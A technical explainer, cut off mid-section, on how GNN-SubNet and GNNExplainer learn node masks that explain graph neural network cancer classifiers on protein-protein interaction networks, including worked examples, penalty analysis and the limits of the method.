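# Global explanations of graph neural networks from sampled graphs, node masks and community detection

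## The classifier, the network and the explanation sought

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data in the form of a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges. It updates each node's representation using those of its neighbours, then makes a prediction from the updated representations. GNNs appeal to biomedical researchers because much of their knowledge of genes and proteins is already in graph form. The usual example is a protein-protein interaction (PPI) network, whose nodes are proteins and whose edges are recorded interactions between them. A researcher can put each patient's measurements on the nodes of a copy of this network and train a GNN on several hundred patients to tell one cancer from another. The trained model makes a prediction for each patient but does not show which proteins that prediction depends on.

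GNN-SubNet is a method and Python package for explaining graph neural network classifiers. Pfeifer, Secic and colleagues (2022) posted it as a preprint in January, and Pfeifer, Saranti and Holzinger (2022) published the final version in *Bioinformatics* that September. They modified GNNExplainer, an existing tool that explains one prediction on one graph, to give a single explanation for the whole model. The output is a ranked set of subnetworks, which are groups of closely linked proteins that seem to matter to the classifier. The researchers applied the method to kidney, breast and lung cancers. The package's documentation and later tests of the method also use the kidney data.

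### One network, many patients

The kidney data come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of molecular profiles of tumours. Each patient has two measurements per gene: its expression (how much messenger RNA the cells make from it) and its DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA that can silence it). Data from more than one layer of molecular biology, like these, are called "multi-omic". The package matches the gene measurements to the proteins in the network by gene name. The classifier's task is to separate patients with kidney renal clear cell carcinoma from a random mix of patients with other cancers.

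*Modified GNN-SubNet* (Milchi, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports that this network has about 4,780 proteins and more than a million interactions. Every patient has the same graph, and only the numbers on the nodes differ. Each patient's data therefore form a table with one row per protein and two columns.

The network's edges come from a database, not from measurements of the people in the study, and the analyst decides how confident an edge must be to be included. According to GNN-SubNet's README, the network file lists two gene names and a confidence score from 0 to 999 for each edge. GNN-SubNet's *Complete Documentation* gives a default cutoff of 950, which would keep only the most confident edges. Cornelis, Mathe and colleagues (2026) used a much lower cutoff in *OmicsGBench*, a benchmark of GNNs on six molecular datasets. They took their edges from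 STRING, a database that pools evidence from laboratory experiments, co-expression and text mining, and kept those scoring at least 0.4 on a scale that runs to 1.

### From node values to a prediction

A GNN works in rounds of message passing, called layers. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule as three operations: each neighbour of a node sends a message, the model aggregates the messages into one, and it updates the node's representation from its old value and that aggregate. After *k* layers, a node's representation depends on everything up to *k* edges away.

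GNN-SubNet's default GNN is the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums over neighbours and passes the sum through a small neural network. As Janczak (2024), in *Influence of graph neural network architecture on explainability of protein-protein interaction networks*, sets it out, the update for node $v$ at layer $k$ is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(k)}\big)\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

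where $h_v$ is the node's representation, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, MLP is the small neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that sets how much the node's own value counts against its neighbours'.

Three nodes are enough to see it work. Suppose protein A interacts with B, and B with C, and each node carries one number. Set $\epsilon$ to 0, and let the small network do nothing more than subtract 2 and turn negative results into 0. Here are two invented patients:

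| Node | Neighbours | Patient 1: value | Sum | Output | Patient 2: value | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| C | B | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |

The model still needs one answer per patient, so graph-level pooling combines all the node outputs into a single quantity. Adding them up gives 2 for both patients. If the final step predicts kidney cancer when the total exceeds 1, both get that prediction, while a patient with values 0, 2 and 0 has a total of 0 and is assigned to the comparison group.

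The two patients get the same total, although A is raised in one and C in the other, because the sum does not record how much each protein contributed. Few proteins in a real network occupy positions as interchangeable as A and C, so less information is lost, but the loss still seems to make classification worse. Cornelis and colleagues compared averaging over nodes with a final step that has separate weights for each node. On three of their six datasets, averaging lowered macro F1 (a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally) by 0.04 to 0.07 on average; on the other three, the effect was smaller and inconsistent. GNN-SubNet appears to use a sum by default instead of an average, but every graph has the same number of nodes, so the sum is the average times a constant and discards the same information.

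GIN is well regarded because it has been proved to distinguish any two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test (a standard procedure for detecting that two graphs differ) can distinguish. No GNN that works by aggregating neighbours can do better. This matters less here because all the patients' graphs have the same connections, so the classifier can only use node values to tell them apart. The proof also does not guarantee that training on a few hundred patients will find the values that matter.

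### Local and global explanations

The explanation is a node mask, which gives each node a learned number between 0 and 1. This number scales the node's features and serves as a measure of its importance. A mask learned for one prediction on one input graph is a local explanation. Kakkad and colleagues call an explanation global when it covers predictions over a whole dataset. In GNN-SubNet, the global explanation is a single mask meant to account for all those predictions.

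Global and local explanations can disagree, as the three-node network shows. For patient 1, a mask of 1, 1 and 0 on A, B and C doesn't change the prediction, because C's value was already 0. For patient 2, the same mask reduces the total to 0 and flips the prediction, which depends on C but not on A. A single mask that preserves both predictions has to keep all three nodes (with B at 1, neither A nor C can go down to one half). The global mask is therefore broader than either local one, and it doesn't show that A matters for one patient and C for the other. If a cancer has subtypes that work through different proteins, a global mask could fail to distinguish them in the same way.

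One can obtain a global mask either by optimising a shared mask directly on many input graphs, as GNN-SubNet does, or by learning a local mask for each graph and aggregating these masks, for example by averaging the values for each node.

Other methods called "global" or "model-level" produce different kinds of explanation. XGNN and GNNInterpreter, which Kakkad and colleagues list among the generation-based methods, construct a new graph that the model assigns strongly to a given class, as a kind of typical example. This is useful for molecules, where the aim is to find which connections the model associates with a property such as toxicity. It is less suitable for patients who all share one PPI network, since a graph with new connections would describe none of them. PGExplainer is closer to what is sought here. *Multi-omics disease module detection with an explainable Greedy Decision Forest*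 describes it as a parameterised modification of GNNExplainer that gives model-level explanations. However, it trains one explainer that produces a separate mask for each graph, so the result is still not a single set of protein importances.

A single mask is meaningful only if each entry refers to the same thing in every input. In a collection of molecules, node 7 may be a carbon atom in one and an oxygen atom in the next, and some molecules have no node 7 at all, so scaling node 7 by 0.9 across the collection would be arbitrary. In the PPI setting, node 7 is the same protein in every patient, so a global mask can apply one number per node to all patients. The shared edges matter later, when the procedure turns node importances into subnetworks.

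### The procedure in order

The GNN-SubNet package takes three inputs: the PPI network, one table per type of measurement (patients in rows, genes in columns), and a file with each patient's class. Its *Usage* page gives the commands, and *Ensemble-GNN* (Pfeifer, Chereda and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same lead author, summarises what they do internally.

1. **Train the classifier.** The default is GIN, with 20 passes through the training data. The package reports accuracy on a test set and a confusion matrix, which counts how many patients of each class the model put in each class.
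2. **Learn the mask.** With the trained model fixed, the explainer repeatedly draws patients at random and adjusts one mask so that the model's predictions survive the scaling, with a penalty that favours small values. The output is `node_mask`. The documentation recommends ten runs of this step.
3. **Weight the edges.** The package converts the node importances into a score for each edge of the PPI network, `edge_mask`.
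4. **Find communities.** A community detection algorithm splits the weighted network into groups of nodes that hang together. These are the subnetworks, which the package returns as `modules`, with a score for each in `module_importances`.
5. **Test the result.** The package's workflow stops at step 4. Whether the mask reflects what the model uses, whether the same subnetworks come back on a second run, and whether they have anything to do with kidney cancer are for the user to establish.

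### Checking the classifier first

Steps 2 to 4 will run on any trained model, even a useless one. Gradient descent (the small repeated adjustments that produce the mask) always gives each node a number, and the community algorithm always returns some division of the network, with one group ranked first. The output doesn't show whether the classifier found a real pattern, so the accuracy from step 1 deserves attention before any protein names.

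This is not a hypothetical worry. Janczak, in another Delft bachelor's thesis, trained three types of GNN ten times each on the kidney data:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| GCN (averages over neighbours) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GraphSAGE (averages neighbours, handles the node's own value separately) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The runs at 0.50 produced models that gave the same answer for every patient. Janczak still ran the explainer on each trained version and obtained a mask every time. One common test of a mask adds noise to the unimportant nodes and counts how often the prediction stays the same. A model with a constant answer would pass this test because its prediction cannot change. Since results varied between runs, a good average for GIN does not show that a particular GIN is accurate, and the accuracy that matters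 is that of the model the mask explains.

That accuracy must be measured on patients not used in training. Milchi reports 73 to about 76 percent for GIN on the kidney data, but describes the model as trained on "the test set", so those figures may not be held-out accuracy. Choosing genes by their association with the disease before setting aside the test patients causes a subtler version of the same problem. Cornelis and colleagues avoided it by selecting genes using only the training patients.

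Accuracy on held-out data needs two comparisons, one of which is with chance, and chance is not always 50 percent. In a Parkinson's dataset that Cornelis and colleagues used, 332 of 535 people are in the larger class, so a model that always predicts that class is right 62 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is 50 percent.

The other comparison is with a model that uses the same measurements but no network. Pfeifer and colleagues report that on breast-cancer expression data, GIN reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, while a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting) reached 0.90. The data clearly contained a signal that GIN missed, so a mask learned from that GIN would reveal almost nothing about breast cancer, however carefully it was learned.

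More often the two kinds of model come out about even. In *OmicsGBench*, with 464 to 711 samples per dataset, the best network-blind model was within one standard deviation of the best GNN on five of the six datasets. Elastic net, a linear model that drops most of its inputs, had the highest mean score on three. Averaging the predictions of each neural model's ten best configurations put a GNN on top in five datasets, but by 0.03 at most, which is within the variation between test folds. Known protein interactions gave no consistent advantage over edges computed from correlations in the data either. (These experiments kept at most a little over three genes per training patient. The full kidney network has far more nodes than that, so the comparison may not carry over exactly.)

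A tie in accuracy provides no evidence that the interactions between proteins helped, though the GNN may well have learned something real and the mask may describe it correctly. The subnetworks will look like connected biology whether or not the interactions helped, because step 4 builds them from PPI edges. An analyst can reasonably treat the mask as a ranking of proteins, but should want separate evidence before drawing conclusions from how the proteins are grouped.

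## Learning a mask for one prediction with GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) presented *GNNExplainer*, the method that GNN-SubNet adapts, as the first general way to explain any GNN on any graph task. GNNExplainer takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and looks for a small part of the input graph and a few node features that together are enough to produce the same prediction. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for instance in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026). Many of the problems that can affect a mask for a whole dataset can also affect a mask for one graph, where they are easier to see.

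### The objective

A classifier gives each class a probability. The entropy of those probabilities, $H(Y)$, measures how uncertain the prediction $Y$ is: it is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 0.69 when two classes have half each. Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction, meaning that it removes as much of the uncertainty as possible:

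$$\max_{G_S}\; \mathrm{MI}\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains when the model receives only the subgraph. $H(Y)$ is a constant, because the model has finished training and its prediction on the full graph does not change. Maximising a constant minus some quantity is the same as minimising the quantity, so the task reduces to minimising the conditional entropy

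$$H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid G_S, X_S}\big[\log P_\Phi(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S)\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the trained model. A limit on the subgraph's size goes with it, since the whole graph would otherwise be an acceptable answer.

But entropy is also low when the model is confident in a class other than the one it originally predicted. Suppose the model gives a patient a 90 percent probability of kidney cancer, one subgraph yields 95 percent, and another yields 2 percent. The second subgraph has the lower entropy (0.10 against 0.20), although it reverses the prediction. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise in practice avoids this by fixing a class $y$ and minimising the cross-entropy, $-\log P_\Phi(Y=y)$, which is 0.05 for the first subgraph and 3.91 for the second.

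The user has to choose $y$. If $y$ is the class the model predicted, the mask explains that prediction. Using the true class instead shows which parts of the input favour the right answer. The two choices differ when the model has misclassified the patient.

### A mask instead of a search

A graph with 100 edges has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible sets of edges to keep, and the kidney network has more than a million edges. Nobody can check every set, so GNNExplainer replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a weight between 0 and 1.

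Ying and colleagues interpret the weight as the probability that the edge belongs to a random subgraph, and they treat the edges as independent of one another. Averaging the loss over all the random subgraphs would bring the impossible sum back. They therefore run the model once, on the average graph, whose edge weights are these probabilities:

$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\; X = X_c\big)$$

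Here $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix (the table of which nodes are linked) for the part of the graph that can affect the prediction, and $X_c$ holds its node features. $M$ contains one unrestricted number per edge, called a mask logit, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns each mask logit into a value between 0 and 1. The expression is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust $M$ while the model's weights stay fixed.

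The theoretical case for this swap is weak. Ying and colleagues argue from Jensen's inequality that, if the loss is convex, the loss on the average graph is an upper bound on the average loss. They concede that neural networks do not meet the convexity condition. The bound also seems to be the wrong way round, because a convex function's value at the average is at most the average of its values. For example, suppose a graph has a single edge with weight $m$, and the model's logit (the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability) is $4m-2$. At $m=0.5$ the loss is 0.69, but the average of the losses with the edge present and absent is 1.13. A low loss on the average graph therefore does not guarantee low losses on the subgraphs it stands for, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

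Fractional weights also create what *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls the "introduced evidence" problem, where any mask value other than 0 or 1 can add meaning or noise that the original input did not contain. For example, setting a protein to 0.4 of its measured expression creates a new input, which may not have appeared in the training data. The independence assumption is another limitation, because independent weights cannot represent "this edge or that one, but not both".

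### Edges, features or nodes

The original method learns an edge mask and a feature mask together. GNN-SubNet uses a node mask. On the kidney data the three would differ as follows:

| Mask | Numbers to learn | What it scales | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | More than a million | Messages between neighbours | Whether a protein's own measurements matter |
| Feature | 2 (expression and methylation) | One type of measurement, on every node | Which proteins matter |
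| Node | About 4,780 | All measurements on one protein | Which of its interactions, or which of its two measurements, matter |

The edge mask has this gap because the GIN update includes a node's own value through the term $(1+\epsilon)h_v$, which crosses no edge. A protein with all its edges masked therefore still contributes to the patient's total. A node mask can remove the protein's measurements, but it leaves the edges in place. In a model with two or more layers, a protein with a mask value of 0 still passes on information from its neighbours, so the node mask assigns no importance to a protein whose main role is to connect two others.

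With either kind of mask, the high-scoring proteins for a patient may be scattered across the network rather than connected. When a GNN classifies a single node, explanations tend to be connected because an edge with no path to that node cannot influence the prediction. Ying and colleagues note that explanations need not be connected when the model classifies a whole graph, because pooling collects information from all of it.

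### Penalties and the cut-off

Keeping everything is the easiest way to preserve a prediction, so the objective needs a reason to let go of edges. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write out the form that most implementations use, where $\omega_{ij}$ is the mask value of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $|E|$ is the number of edges:

$$\min_\Omega\; -\log P_\Phi(Y=y) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} \;+\; \beta H(\Omega)$$

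$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)} \big[\omega_{ij}\log \omega_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\log(1-\omega_{ij})\big]$$

The size penalty adds $\alpha$ to the loss for each edge kept at full weight. An edge with a weak but real influence may reduce the rest of the loss by less than $\alpha$, so the choice of $\alpha$ determines how strong an edge's influence must be for the mask to keep it. The entropy penalty is highest at a mask value of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so it makes the mask look more decisive even when the evidence is inconclusive.

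In all their experiments, Ying and colleagues set the weight of the size penalty to 0.005 and that of the corresponding penalty on features to 0.1.

The last step turns the mask into a subgraph by dropping edges with low values. In the original experiments, the researchers chose a target size in advance and searched for the highest threshold that left at least that many edges. The target was the size of the known answer on synthetic graphs and 10 on real data. The size of the explanation was therefore an input to the method, and analysts of real data have no known answer to base it on.

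Li, Han and colleagues (2024) illustrate this on a protein network in *CGMega*. Their model classifies genes as cancer genes or not, and they ran GNNExplainer on each prediction to find the gene's "module". They kept at most 20 edges, all above a threshold and within two steps of the gene, so a connected module can have at most 21 genes regardless of the biology. Across the modules of 358 known breast cancer genes, *TP53* appeared most often, in 139. A different cap would presumably have changed the counts.

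The cut-off may also separate values that barely differ. Ying and colleagues report training their masks for 100 to 300 epochs with Adam, a common version of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam changes each number by roughly the learning rate per step, so 300 steps would change a mask logit by about 0.3 and move a mask value from 0.50 to 0.57. If those settings are accurate, the mask values were still near the middle of their range when the cut-off was applied. GNN-SubNet does not need a cut-off at this point because it passes all the node values to the next step.

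### One step by hand

In an example with two nodes, both nodes have the feature value 1, and the model's logit is $4m_1 - 2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the node mask values. The model therefore uses only node 1. With the full input, the logit is 2, so the predicted class has a probability of 0.88.

Let both mask logits, $a_1$ and $a_2$, start at 0, which makes both mask values 0.5. The masked input gives a logit of 0 and a probability $p$ of 0.5. The loss is $-\log p$, plus the mean mask value, plus the entropy penalty averaged over the two nodes, each with a weight of 1. The gradient for each mask logit has three parts:

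| Part of the loss | Gradient for $a_1$ | Gradient for $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-\log p$ | $-(1-0.5) \times 4 \times 0.25 = -0.5$ | 0 |
| Mean mask value | $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ | $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ |
| Entropy penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $-0.375$ | $+0.125$ |

The factor 0.25 is the slope of the sigmoid at 0. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1 takes the mask logits to 0.375 and −0.125, and the mask values to about 0.59 and 0.47.

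The entropy penalty has no effect on the first step, because its slope is zero at 0.5. On the second step it raises the value for node 1 and lowers the value for node 2, and they reach about 0.67 and 0.43. He and colleagues prove in general that when masks start around 0.5, the prediction and the size penalty determine the direction of the first step, and the entropy penalty then speeds up movement in that direction. In the standard implementations, masks do start around 0.5 on average.

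The starting values therefore matter. Suppose that node 2, which the model ignores, starts with a mask logit above 1, which corresponds to a mask value above 0.73. The entropy penalty then pushes the mask value up more strongly than the size penalty pushes it down, so the value climbs towards 1 and node 2 ends up with as high a score as node 1.

Giving the two penalties equal weight exaggerates the problem on large graphs, but the problem remains on small graphs with common settings. He and colleagues used a size weight of 0.005 and an entropy weight of 1 in one experiment. With their formula, the tipping point for an edge with no effect is a mask logit of 0.005 times the number of edges. On a graph with 20 edges, that is a mask value of 0.525, which a random start can easily exceed. On a graph with 1,000 edges, it is 0.993, and the entropy penalty hardly acts on any single edge, so the mask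 values may never settle near 0 or 1.

The mask is usually initialized at random, and the loss has many local minima, so different runs can end at different masks. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures, for every explainer of this kind, how much runs with different random seeds disagree.

### The original experiments and later comparisons

Ying and colleagues first tested the method on graphs built so that the correct explanation was known. For one dataset they generated a random network of 300 nodes, attached 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a triangle on top) and added some random edges. The GNN had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. A second dataset joined two such networks and added node features. The other two each used a binary tree with 80 attached shapes, six-node rings in one and three-by-three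 grids in the other. The GNNs reached at least 95 percent accuracy on these tasks.

The researchers counted an explanation as accurate if it gave high scores to the edges of the planted shape. They compared GNNExplainer with the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each edge, and with the attention weights of a GNN that learns how much each neighbour counts. GNNExplainer was 17.1 percent more accurate on average, and up to 43.0 percent more accurate on the grids.

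GNNExplainer also explained predictions on 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. It picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic. On 2,000 Reddit discussions, its explanations of question-and-answer threads showed two or three people answering many others. For both datasets, the paper gives selected examples but no accuracy score. It also sketches a way to merge several explanations into a prototype for a class.

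Later work cast doubt on the planted answers. Himmelhuber et al. (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction about as well as the whole house. An explainer that returned only the square would therefore score lower for giving a smaller and equally adequate explanation. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that trivial baselines, such as a random node or edge, can recover the supposed answer on some existing benchmarks. It also found that leading explainers fail when the true explanation is large, which is a problem for anyone looking for disease processes that involve dozens of proteins.

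Comparisons on real data gave mixed results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, tested three explainers on citation networks. GraphMask, which learns a separate edge mask for each layer of the GNN, did best overall. On one network with a two-layer model, deleting the edges that GNNExplainer chose lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.58 for GraphMask. With a 64-layer model, the drops were 0.28 and 0.60. GNNExplainer did better on the same network with an attention-based model, where its drop was 0.45 and GraphMask's was 0.23. Kosan and colleagues compared seven methods that look for sufficient subgraphs and found that none was best on every dataset.

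GIN, GNN-SubNet's default model, may be particularly hard to explain. He and colleagues cite a comparison by Longa and colleagues in which explainers did much worse on GIN than on simpler GNNs. They also cite tests in which existing explainers struggled to beat a random choice of edges. These results are much weaker than those from 2019, though none of the comparisons used several hundred patients on one shared protein network.

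### Important nodes with low values

A high mask value for a node or edge means that lowering it would harm the prediction, at least near the final mask. A low value is harder to interpret because it can have causes other than irrelevance.

The mask can also fail to show evidence against the prediction. He and colleagues trained a one-layer GNN to decide whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, in graphs of 2,000 nodes where 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest were grey. When the answer was red, GNNExplainer gave high values to edges from red nodes. It gave values of about 0 to edges from both blue and grey nodes, although blue neighbours count against the answer and grey ones have no effect. The mask had a cosine similarity of 0.998 (where 1 is a perfect match) to a much simpler one that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the rest.

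He and colleagues prove that the mask follows the sign of the gradient when that sign stays the same for all mask values. In their tests on real graph-classification data, the gradient changed sign between mask values of 0 and 1 for nearly every edge, so the proof may not apply to a patient classifier. The researchers still found the two kinds of mask similar. The mask is still likely to confuse opposing evidence with irrelevant evidence, because training favours a lower mask value for both kinds of node. A protein whose expression counts against kidney cancer could therefore disappear from the explanation of a kidney patient. The researchers' remedy is to run the explainer again with the other class as the target.

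A model can also predict one of its classes by default. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), drawing on work by Faber and colleagues, describes a GNN that predicts class 0 unless the graph contains evidence for class 1, so no part of the graph supports a prediction of class 0. Similarly, the three-node network from the previous section assigns a patient to the comparison group unless the total exceeds 1. Setting the mask to zero for all three proteins leaves that prediction unchanged, so the smallest explanation for a comparison patient contains no proteins.

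Redundancy is probably the most serious cause in biology. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026) emphasise in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* that complex diseases involve redundant pathways. If one protein is blocked, the signal may take another route. Measurements of proteins in the same pathway also often rise and fall together, so a classifier can get the same information from several of them.

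To see the effect on a mask, change the two-node model so that the logit is $4m_1 + 4m_2 - 2$. Either node is now enough for the prediction. With the same penalties as before, the losses are:

| $m_1$, $m_2$ | Probability of the predicted class | $-\log p$ | Mean mask value | Entropy penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.998 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
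| 0, 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| 0, 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.13 |

The two best masks each keep one node and drop the other. If both values start close to 0.5, gradient descent keeps whichever node started slightly higher, so the random initialization determines which of two equally important proteins appears in the result. The entropy penalty pushes the values from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, since this changes nothing else in the loss. Reducing the weight of the size penalty below about 0.25 would help, because keeping both nodes would then give the lowest loss. It would not help if the second node added nothing once the first was present.

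Whether the mask 1, 0 is a good explanation depends on what the user wants. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) requires explanations to be both sufficient and necessary. Node 1 is sufficient because the model makes the same prediction from it alone, but it is not necessary because node 2 can replace it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a minimal subgraph that is enough to determine the class and an explanation that includes every possible cause of the prediction, and shows that the two aims can conflict. GNNExplainer's size penalty favours minimal explanations, which suit someone who wants a short list of proteins sufficient for a diagnosis. Someone looking for everything in the disease process that the model responds to needs an explanation that includes every possible cause, and for that purpose a low mask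 value is not evidence that a protein is unimportant.

### When zero does not mean absent

Multiplying an edge or a feature by 0 is meant to remove it. This works for an edge, because an edge with weight 0 carries no message, but whether it works for a measurement depends on what 0 means on that measurement's scale.

Researchers often standardise gene expression so that each gene has a mean of 0 across the patients. The mask then measures what happens when a patient's value moves towards the average. If they rescale each gene to run from 0 to 1 instead, 0 is the gene's lowest value in the dataset. Methylation is often given as a fraction, where 0 means that the DNA carries no methyl marks, which tends to go with an active gene. A node mask scales both measurements together, so on unstandardised data it can give a protein an odd combination of silent expression and unmethylated DNA.

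Standardised data cause a problem for patients with typical values. Suppose the logit is $4x_1m_1 - 2$, where $x_1$ is the standardised expression of protein 1 and $m_1$ is its mask value. If a patient has $x_1 = 0$, the logit is −2 for any $m_1$, so the model assigns the patient to the comparison group. The gradient of the prediction with respect to $m_1$ is zero, so the size penalty pushes $m_1$ down as if the model ignored the protein. But the model would have made the opposite prediction if $x_1$ had been 1.

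Ying and colleagues recognised this problem and built a correction into their feature mask $F$. They replace a masked feature with a random value $Z$ drawn from the values that the feature takes in the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

The model receives the patient's own value at $F = 1$ and the random one at $F = 0$. The formula also works for one protein at a time. For the patient with $x_1 = 0$, a draw of $Z = 1$ changes the logit from −2 to 2 when the mask is 0, which reverses the prediction. Keeping the patient's own value now lowers the loss, so the mask value rises. Yuan and colleagues describe related solutions in other explainers. ZORRO replaces the features it has not selected with random noise, and GraphMask learns a replacement for each message it drops.

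Random replacement also requires choosing which patients supply the values. Values from the whole dataset show what distinguishes this patient from a typical one, while values from the comparison group show what distinguishes the patient from that group. Proteins in the same pathway tend to vary together, so drawing a value for each protein separately can produce combinations of levels that never occur in a real patient. The model's predictions for such combinations may reveal little about how it makes predictions for real patients.

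## Learning one mask for the whole dataset from sampled graphs

GNN-SubNet keeps GNNExplainer's approach but fits a single mask to many patients. Running the classifier on every patient before each mask update would take a lot of computation on a network with more than a million edges, so GNN-SubNet uses a small random sample of patients and occasionally draws a new one.

### The algorithm

Milchi, who adapted GNN-SubNet's code to produce local masks as well, gives most of the settings. An epoch here means one update of the mask, not a pass through the data.

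1. Freeze the trained classifier and give every protein a random mask logit.
2. Draw a sample of patients at random from the dataset.
3. Multiply each sampled patient's measurements by the mask, run the classifier on the result, and compute that patient's loss.
4. Add up the losses and use gradient descent to update the mask.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. Every 50 epochs, replace the sample with a new random one, but keep the mask as it is.
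6. Stop after 300 epochs, by which time the mask has seen six samples.
7. Start again from a new random mask, for ten runs in all, and combine the results.

Milchi calls the sample size "customizable" but does not give a value. The functions in GNN-SubNet's documentation have no argument called a sample size, though they do have an unexplained one called `explainer_lambda`, which defaults to 0.8. The documentation also does not explain how several runs are combined into one `node_mask`. The mean for each protein would be the obvious choice, but anyone who relies on the combined mask should confirm the rule in the version of the code they use.

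The number of runs is easy to get wrong. The general function `explain()` does one run by default, while the GIN-specific function does ten. The sample code in GNN-SubNet's README uses three, but the comment above it mentions four and recommends ten.

### The loss and its weights

For a sample $S$ of patients, the loss that Milchi describes is

$$L(M) = \sum_{i \in S}\Big[-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y_i \mid G,\, X_i \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\sigma(M_v) + \frac{0.1}{|V|}\sum_{v} H\big(\sigma(M_v)\big)\Big]$$

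where $M_v$ is the mask logit of protein $v$, $|V|$ is the number of proteins, $X_i$ holds patient $i$'s measurements, and $H$ is the entropy of a single mask value, as in GNNExplainer. The three terms are the prediction loss, a size penalty with a weight of 1 and an entropy penalty with a weight of 0.1. The penalties don't depend on the patient, but the sum includes them once per patient, so their weight relative to the prediction loss stays the same for any sample size.

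Because both penalties are averages over proteins, the penalty for keeping one protein shrinks as the number of proteins grows. On the kidney network, lowering one mask value from 1 to 0 reduces the penalty by 1/4,780 of a unit per patient, or about 0.0002. On a 30-node network, the reduction is 0.033, about 160 times as much. The same weights therefore penalize a weak protein far less in the kidney data than in a small test network.

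These weights stop the mask values of irrelevant nodes from climbing towards 1 just because they started high. The tipping point is now a mask logit of 10, or a mask value of 0.99995, which an ordinary random start will not reach. But the entropy penalty does little to push values towards 0 or 1, which may contribute to the low sparsity that Milchi found.

### Negative losses that the formula cannot produce

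Milchi tested the code on synthetic data, in which every graph has the same 30 nodes and edges. After training a GIN for 20 epochs, Milchi ran GNN-SubNet and the single-graph version for 300 epochs each and plotted the loss. Both curves are below zero.

The formula cannot give a negative loss, because it adds the prediction term $-\log P$, the mean mask value and the entropy, and none of these can be negative. The prediction term is at least 0 because a probability is at most 1. Milchi suggests that the mean mask value was smaller than the sum of the other two terms. That would make the loss negative only if the code subtracted those two terms instead of adding them.

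A sign error in the entropy alone would not explain the curves. The intended sign is clear enough, because *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020), which also learns a node mask, minimises entropy to make node importance binary. If the code subtracted the entropy instead, with a weight of 0.1, the mean mask value would still outweigh it except when the mask is almost zero. The lowest possible loss per patient would then be about −0.000005, which is too close to zero to notice on a plot.

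The prediction term is therefore the more likely source. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the code used the raw score where the formula has the log-probability, a score of 5 would contribute −5 to the loss. Summing such contributions over several patients would give a much lower total, and GNN-SubNet's curve is far below that of the single-graph version. This explanation is a guess, which a user could test by printing the three terms separately for one epoch.

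Under the printed loss, a patient whose prediction is already secure has little further influence on the mask. If the loss used raw scores instead, that patient would keep raising the mask values of proteins that increase the score. The mask could also lower the loss by raising the scores of both classes together, which would not make the prediction more secure. The arguments below assume the printed formula.

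### What the samples approximate

The quantity of interest is the average loss over all $D$ patients in the dataset:

$$J(M) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} L_i(M)$$

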